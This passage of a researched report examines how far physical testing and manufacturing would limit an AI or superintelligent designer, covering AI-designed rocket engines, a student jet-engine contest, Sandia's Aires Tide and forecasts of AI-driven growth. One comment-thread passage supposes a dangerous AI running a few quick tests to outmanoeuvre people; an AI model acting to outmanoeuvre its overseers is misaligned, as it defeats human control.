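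The agent also caught one of its own mistakes. It had combined the temperatures from one cooling design with the geometry of another, and it noticed this and repeated the calculation even though a stress program had reported a pass. This is encouraging, because mismatched data caused much of the trouble with the A380's wiring. But He and colleagues estimate that the whole job would take an engineer about three hours, so the trial isn't evidence of design beyond human ability.

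The trial also illustrates the risk that a simulator will be less accurate on designs picked by searching through many of them. The agent chose injectors using a machine-learned simulator trained on a slower simulation. The learned simulator's spray angles differed from the slower simulation's by an average of 3.7 degrees on injectors held back from training, and by 5.9 degrees on 140 injectors picked by a search. Its pressure errors, however, were smaller on those 140 injectors.

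A search tends to favour designs that the simulator overestimates. Suppose 100 designs are equally good and the simulator's estimates have a typical random error of 3%. The design that looks best will, on average, look about 7.5% better than it is. With a million designs, the figure is nearly 15%. A more intelligent designer who searches more widely would therefore be more exposed to errors in the simulator. The designer could allow for this, but only if they knew roughly how large the errors are.

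He and his colleagues write that materials tests, tests with cold liquid and firings are still necessary before anyone could approve the chamber for use. Their simulations leave out ignition, unstable combustion and wear over many firings.

### Student jet engines

In spring 2026 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held the JARVIS Challenge, a contest to find out whether AI could speed up the design, building and testing of a jet engine. According to MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?*, 31 undergraduates in seven teams had four weeks to make a small engine with 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (roughly 220 to 445 newtons). Many of the students had never seen the inside of a gas turbine. They had essentially unlimited use of leading language models, along with professional design software and machine shops.

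One team withdrew in the first week, and three became finalists. Of these, only Fast and Fractured got its small combustor, the part where the fuel burns, to ignite on the first attempt. The combustor then reached full power and burned steadily on jet fuel. None of the team's members had worked on gas turbines before, and they had relied heavily on AI to compare possible designs.

Two teams reached a test of the whole engine. Fast and Fractured had to stop when the rotor rubbed against its housing and seized. The other team, 811 Crew, won with an engine that started and produced net thrust. Its members had resisted using AI and relied on what they had learned in gas turbine courses and in the workshop.

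MIT AeroAstro doesn't give the cause of the seizure. A rotor can rub because the designer left too little room for it to expand. A nickel-alloy rotor with a radius of 5 centimetres grows by about a third of a millimetre when it warms by 500°C, and the gap around it in a small engine is often no bigger than that. A better designer would allow for this expansion. But a rotor can also rub because someone made or assembled it slightly off-centre, in which case the design may have been correct.

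The contest is weak evidence about whether AI helps. Every team could use AI, so there was no comparison group, and the teams differed in experience. Zachary Cordero, one of the professors in charge, said that performance correlated strongly with year in school. Another, Andreea Bobu, said that the fastest team was experienced and used AI heavily, while scepticism about AI had slowed the winners down. A fairer trial would need many more teams of similar experience and would randomly assign which of them could use AI, much as the researchers in the egg-drop experiment decided who could test.

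Zolti Spakovszky, one of the organisers and the director of MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said that manufacturing was the slowest step, not design or analysis. The AI tools found suppliers, but those suppliers had no interest in the students' deadline, and the ones who delivered were mostly people the students already knew. The remaining teams had an initial design after one week, so a tool that produced designs instantly might have saved them only about one of the four weeks. A good designer could save more time by choosing parts that are quick to make.

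### The Aires Tide test vehicle

Aires Tide is a 3.4-metre-tall cone intended to carry instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience in flight. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that normally takes about two years. They used AI tools to shape the internal structure, place components such as sensors, and improve how the vehicle handled heat and stress.

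These claims come from the developer and its sponsor, the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Both say that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper than usual. NNSA (2026) also says the work was seven times faster, but cutting two years to five months makes it less than five times faster. The two test flights took place in May, about seven months after the work began, not within the five months as Aerospace Testing International reported.

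Much of the time saved probably came from 3D printing. The team printed the whole structure as seven nested pieces in less than six days. Engineers using the same printer without AI might have been nearly as fast, but neither organisation describes making that comparison.

Aires Tide also went through several prototypes. The team printed one in carbon fibre in January and tested smaller versions before making the final one from a nickel alloy. Sandia's engineers could draw on decades of flights by similar cones. The May flights used a half-size vehicle, which fell from about 9,750 metres. Even without air resistance, it would have reached only about 440 metres per second, whereas the warhead of a long-range missile re-enters the atmosphere at about 7,000. Heating rises roughly with the cube of the speed, so these flights couldn't show whether the design would survive the conditions it is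 meant to measure.

### LEAP 71's rocket engines

LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, has the longest series of fired engines among these trials. Its program, Noyron, turns a specification into a complete 3D-printable design without anyone drawing the parts. Noyron applies physics and engineering rules that people have put into it, and is not a language model. The same specification always gives the same design. Noyron is therefore better evidence of how much of their knowledge engineers can write down as rules than of what a new kind of mind could work out.

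In June 2024 LEAP 71 fired its first engine, which burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test* reports that the engine worked on the first try and completed all its tests. *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, by Airborne Engineering, which runs the British test site, confirms the thrust and a long burn but doesn't mention whether the engine worked on the first try.

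In that successful test, the chamber stayed cooler than LEAP 71 had predicted, at around 140°C, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP71 successfully hot fire tests aerospike engine*. An error in the other direction could have damaged the engine. LEAP 71 used the measurements to update Noyron before it designed an aerospike, an engine whose exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike instead of through a bell. The spike is hard to cool because it sits in hot gas. Fraunhofer ILT, the German research institute that heat-treated the aerospike, reports in *From computational design to first-try hot-fire* that this engine also fired successfully on the first attempt.

 

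LEAP 71 test-fired about one engine a month for 18 months and fed the measurements back into Noyron, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. The company deliberately made each engine different to find out where Noyron's physics was wrong. The larger engines burn methane, which is harder to model than kerosene because its density changes a lot with temperature and pressure.

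| Engine | Earlier Noyron engines fired | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kN, kerosene | None | Worked, including a long burn |
| 5 kN aerospike, kerosene | The first 5 kN engine | Worked on the first attempt |
| 20 kN with a bell nozzle, methane | About 18 months of tests | Ran stably at its intended thrust |
| 20 kN aerospike, methane | About 18 months of tests | Reached full pressure, but start-up trouble limited it to one burn |
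| 200 kN aerospike, methane | Two smaller aerospikes, among others | Printed; firing planned for later in 2026 |

LEAP 71 says it went from specification to ignition of the 20 kN engines in less than three weeks. Its chief executive, Josefine Lissner, claims that Noyron now gets kerosene engines right first time and is close to doing so for methane. This is plausible, since engineers have burned kerosene in rockets for some 70 years and the company also had its own measurements. But companies choose which firings to announce. A list of every engine, with the predicted and measured temperatures and pressures, would be much better evidence than a few successful first attempts.

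LEAP 71's testing also fits what Thomke found with programmable chips. Noyron and 3D printing made each new engine cheap, so the company test-fired more of them.

The 200 kN engine is a bigger step. Aspire Space (2026), the customer, announced in March that a Chinese manufacturer had successfully printed it on the first attempt, in 289 hours. That doesn't show that the engine works. Large combustion chambers are more prone to unstable burning, which is very hard to predict by calculation. Engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests to fix it in the F-1 engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket. If the 200 kN engine runs stably in its first firings, it will be better evidence for design by calculation than any of the smaller engines.

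### Proteins and proofs

A low success rate matters much less when tests are cheap. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could reason and write code to design new proteins, each meant to bind to a chosen target molecule. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, though specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound.

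Nearly nine in ten designs therefore failed, but a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a batch of 20 has a 90% chance of containing at least one that binds (1 − 0.89^20). Airliner developers cannot build 20 different aircraft and keep the one that flies. The models also started with a great deal of existing data, including the measured protein structures that made AlphaFold possible. To become a useful drug, a protein that binds must also be safe and reach the right part of the body.

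In mathematics, AI doesn't need a laboratory. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

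AI often fails at mathematics too. In October OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. The other attempts used only computing time. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day later because of a sign error, which damaged no equipment.

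A computer can check a proof completely because the problem statement contains all the relevant facts. An engineer's simulator is a weaker check because its model doesn't match the physical system exactly. Digital logic comes closest to mathematics in this respect, which may be why AI agents have done so well at it.

In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. They proved that a smooth outside force can drive the flow to infinite speed. The agents needed no measurements because the question was about the equations themselves. An engineer who wants to know where air will separate from a particular wing starts from much the same equations, but also needs to know how rough the wing is and how turbulent the incoming air is.

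## Forecasts of how far testing would slow a superintelligent designer

OpenAI's agents finished their proof in 88 hours partly because they never had to wait for hardware. A superintelligent aircraft designer would have to wait for some hardware, and forecasters disagree widely about how long.

### Speeding up one part of a job

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share. Amdahl's law applies to any process with several parts:

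speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Suppose a ten-year programme consists of six years of thinking and four years of building and testing. It would take 4.6 years if the thinking were 10 times faster and 4.06 years if it were 100 times faster. Even instant thinking would leave the four years of building and testing, so faster thinking alone can't make the programme more than 2.5 times faster. If the designer also halved the building and testing time, the programme would take two years.

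Amdahl's law doesn't say how far the building and testing could shrink. That depends on what those four years consist of:

time left = n(b + t) + a

A four-year programme might consist of six rounds of testing, each with four months to make the hardware and two to test it, followed by a year for regulatory approval. Halving the number of rounds would save 18 months, and so would cutting manufacturing from four months to one per round. Doing both would leave 21 months, 12 of them for approval.

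### What the forecasters expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be. More intelligence may do little for a laboratory that lacks data, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He thinks that when experiments must follow one another, a large project may have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce. He still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

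Dario Amodei argues that much of biology's progress comes from a few new tools, which people could often have invented earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes. He also thinks most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, keeps the same definition of powerful AI.

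In the ten-year example, a tenfold speed-up would require instant thinking and a cut in building and testing time from four years to one. Amodei's forecast therefore relies on AI speeding up experiments, which he expects it to do by directing laboratory robots and inventing new measurement methods. A critic in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks he is still too cautious, and doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the limits he describes are unavoidable.

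Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. Their most useful example for engineers is the self-driving car. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of trials much larger than the last. If a company can only triple its fleet each year, it needs seven years to go from 10 cars to 10,000, even if its software is good enough at the start.

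However, Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast covers adoption as well as development. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange whole buildings. Even if a new aircraft worked the first time, airlines might take decades to replace their fleets with it. Kapoor and Narayanan also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent, so they aren't forecasting what a superintelligent designer could do. In May 2026 they restated their view that AI will change the labour market slowly, but noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

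Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford, expect much faster change. In 2025 they argued that AI might bring about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Part of their case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains this loop by supposing that the number of chips is fixed and that the quality of AI algorithms doubles r times whenever the total research on them doubles. If r is 1.5, each doubling of quality takes about 80% as long as the one before, and progress accelerates until it meets some other limit. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the one before. 80,000 Hours thinks there is a good chance that r is above 1. The experiments in this loop run on computers, so a superintelligent designer could arrive before anyone builds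 new physical test facilities such as wind tunnels.

The other part is an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. They also discuss the argument that an economy could double every week.

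Damon Binder, of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, makes a more cautious calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), using US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another. Binder finds that if machines did all the work, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, in the same series, gives a bolder estimate of four to eight months per doubling.

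| Forecast | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Progress in biology | About 10 times faster |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Effects on the economy | Decades |
| Forethought | Physical output, fastest case | Doubles every week |
| Binder | Output of a fully automated economy | Doubles in one to two years |

None of these forecasts is an estimate of how long it would take to develop one new machine. Binder's comes closest to avoiding the question, because it assumes no new technology and its robots copy things people have already designed and tested. An economy twice the size could run twice as many fatigue tests at once, but each test would take as long as before.

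### How many rounds thought can remove

In a comment thread on Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, one participant granted that a million fast AIs would design a rocket much sooner than people could, but saw little room to speed up building and testing it. They also thought some tests would always be necessary, partly because a supplier might send a part that doesn't match its specification, so the rocket on the pad would differ from the one in the simulation. Another participant replied that more data already means fewer tests, and asked why, if enough planning can reduce the number of tests to one, it couldn't reduce it to zero.

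The commenter said that an AI could inspect parts for faults, but an inspection is also a physical test. Going from one test to none also saves less than it seems to, because the machine's first use will show whether the design was right, even if nobody calls it a test. The commenter's better point was that a dangerous AI would not have to eliminate tests if it could run a few quickly enough to outmanoeuvre people.

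The book supplement's list of substitutes for tests included running many at once, which good planning could make much more effective. In the earlier example of an engine with 1,024 possible causes of shaking, ten well-chosen tests each halve the list. If the engineers number the causes in binary and can design a test for each of the ten digits, they could run all ten tests at once on separate engines and find the cause in one round instead of ten.

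But this works only if the engineers know all the possible causes beforehand and one failure doesn't hide another. If an engine shakes itself apart after ten seconds, engineers can't discover that one of its seals wears out after ten hours. They have to fix the shaking first, so finding both faults takes two rounds of testing no matter how many engines they have. A more intelligent designer could reduce the number of rounds by making fewer mistakes that hide others. Amodei's argument that discoveries are mostly independent therefore seems more convincing for separate laboratory tools than for faults in a single aircraft.

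### How fast anyone could build test hardware

The most detailed manufacturing figures are for robots. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The supply of precision gearboxes for the robots' joints would currently limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, making 1.5 to 3 million robots a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030.

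These forecasts are based on ordinary people running the factories, so a superintelligence might do better. But past emergencies suggest that even urgent projects take years. During the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, but the country still took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Binder also expects a slow start, with total output taking several years to double and electricity generation about four if human-level AI arrived today. A superintelligent designer would at first have to order its prototypes from existing factories, and manufacturing was the slowest step for the students in MIT's jet engine contest. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* similarly distinguishes how fast today's equipment could multiply from how fast equipment designed for rapid growth could.

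Binder isn't worried about a few jobs that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law (1/0.05 = 20), but it only holds if adding workers speeds up the task, and a one-year corrosion test takes a year however many engineers work on it.

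The fastest forecasts rely on machines that nobody has designed yet. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's 2025 essay, one reader suggests that a superintelligence could grow biological robots, since fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days. Flies show that such rapid growth is physically possible, but they evolved through an enormous number of failed trials over hundreds of millions of years. Anyone who predicts weekly doubling has to assume that the superintelligence has already developed a wholly new kind of machine, so the forecast isn't evidence that developing one would be quick.

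### Whether regulators set the pace

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) lists experiments, factories and aircraft safety certification among the bottlenecks in research, and argues that even incredibly powerful AI would mainly relieve only some of them. Amodei counts supersonic flight among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fears have held back, and thinks AI could eventually help people improve the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers rapidly expand experiments on people and organisations.

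Binder predicts that regulation will slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because robot factories would move to whichever country allowed them and make that country rich. This is plausible for factories and weapons, but less plausible for airliners, which need approval from the countries they fly to. If a country waived flight tests, its airliners could carry passengers only at home and to countries that accepted its certificate.

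How much time AI could save also depends on what a required test is for. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* contrasts early drug trials, which researchers run quickly to learn how a drug behaves, with large late trials, which mainly establish whether it works. Aircraft makers' own development flights are like the early trials, and certification flights are like the late ones. Better prediction would mainly reduce the number of development flights, so certification would take up a growing share of the programme.

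### Automated laboratories in 2026

AI companies are meanwhile paying for more experiments. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI connected one of its models to a robot-run laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, where the model designed biology experiments and used the results to plan more. By OpenAI's account, the system ran more than 36,000 reactions in six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. The robots made it possible to run many tests in parallel, about 6,000 per round, but the model still needed several rounds in sequence.

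Physical experiments can take much longer than simulated ones. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes new materials, attempted 58 in 17 days, or between three and four a day. Meyer's *AI accelerating scientific discovery* compares this with Kosmos, an AI system that completes 200 runs in half a day because its experiments are calculations. A-Lab's furnace heats samples no faster than any other furnace. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that Berkeley's supercomputers support the laboratory's work, and that the next one, Doudna, should connect AI tools directly to scientific instruments.

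Investors have also funded physical laboratories. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in September 2025, which Meyer says was for building laboratories rather than training a better model. Medra, which is developing self-driving laboratories, has $52 million, according to LabCritics' *Google DeepMind’s Co-Scientist Graduates from Research Demo to Nature Paper* (2026). In October, Google Research (2026) published a post on building blocks for autonomous wet laboratories, which handle liquids and living cells.

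In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. The company aims to automate the whole cycle of proposing an experiment, running it and evaluating the result, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026). The AI Corner quotes Dean as saying that in many domains "you can fully computerize that whole loop". Aircraft development can't be fully computerized, at least while simulations are unreliable near the stall.

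Companies would have little reason to buy furnaces and robots if they expected thought to replace experiments. The purchases suggest that the buyers expect experiments to become more valuable as AI produces more ideas to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of those ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. But investors often back companies that they think will probably fail, and these sums are tiny compared with the tens of billions of dollars that AI companies spend on computing. The spending is better evidence that experiments matter in biology and chemistry than it is of how many experiments a superintelligence would need.

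Automation can also produce wrong results faster. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, mixed-up samples and gradual drift among the problems with biological experiments. In 2024, chemists who re-examined A-Lab's published results argued that it had misidentified many of the materials it made. A designer who relies on thousands of automated tests needs a way to detect errors they all share.

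### How little data the forecasts have

By Amdahl's law, instant thinking would make a programme 10 times faster if thinking takes up 90% of the time, but only 1.4 times faster if it takes up 30%. None of these forecasters measured that share in real engineering projects, and the 60% in the ten-year example is invented.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they haven't tried to put probabilities on theirs. Binder has the most data, but the data describe American industry in 2017, when people did the work. Denain and Rivière warn that the rapid growth in humanoid robots started from a tiny base, and that most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. All of these are estimates by one or two researchers, not surveys of people who run test programmes. Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus have opened a set of questions about robots, which will let people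 check some predictions later.

Small differences in assumptions also multiply. In the example with six rounds of testing, a sceptic might expect a superintelligence to save one round and nothing else, which leaves 42 months. An enthusiast might expect a single round, with a month to make the hardware and a month to test it, followed by three months for approval. That is five months, about an eighth as long, although both forecasts assume the same programme and instant thinking. Manufacturers could narrow the gap between such forecasts by recording how much of each programme their engineers spend waiting for hardware, and how many of the faults they find were already visible in the drawings.
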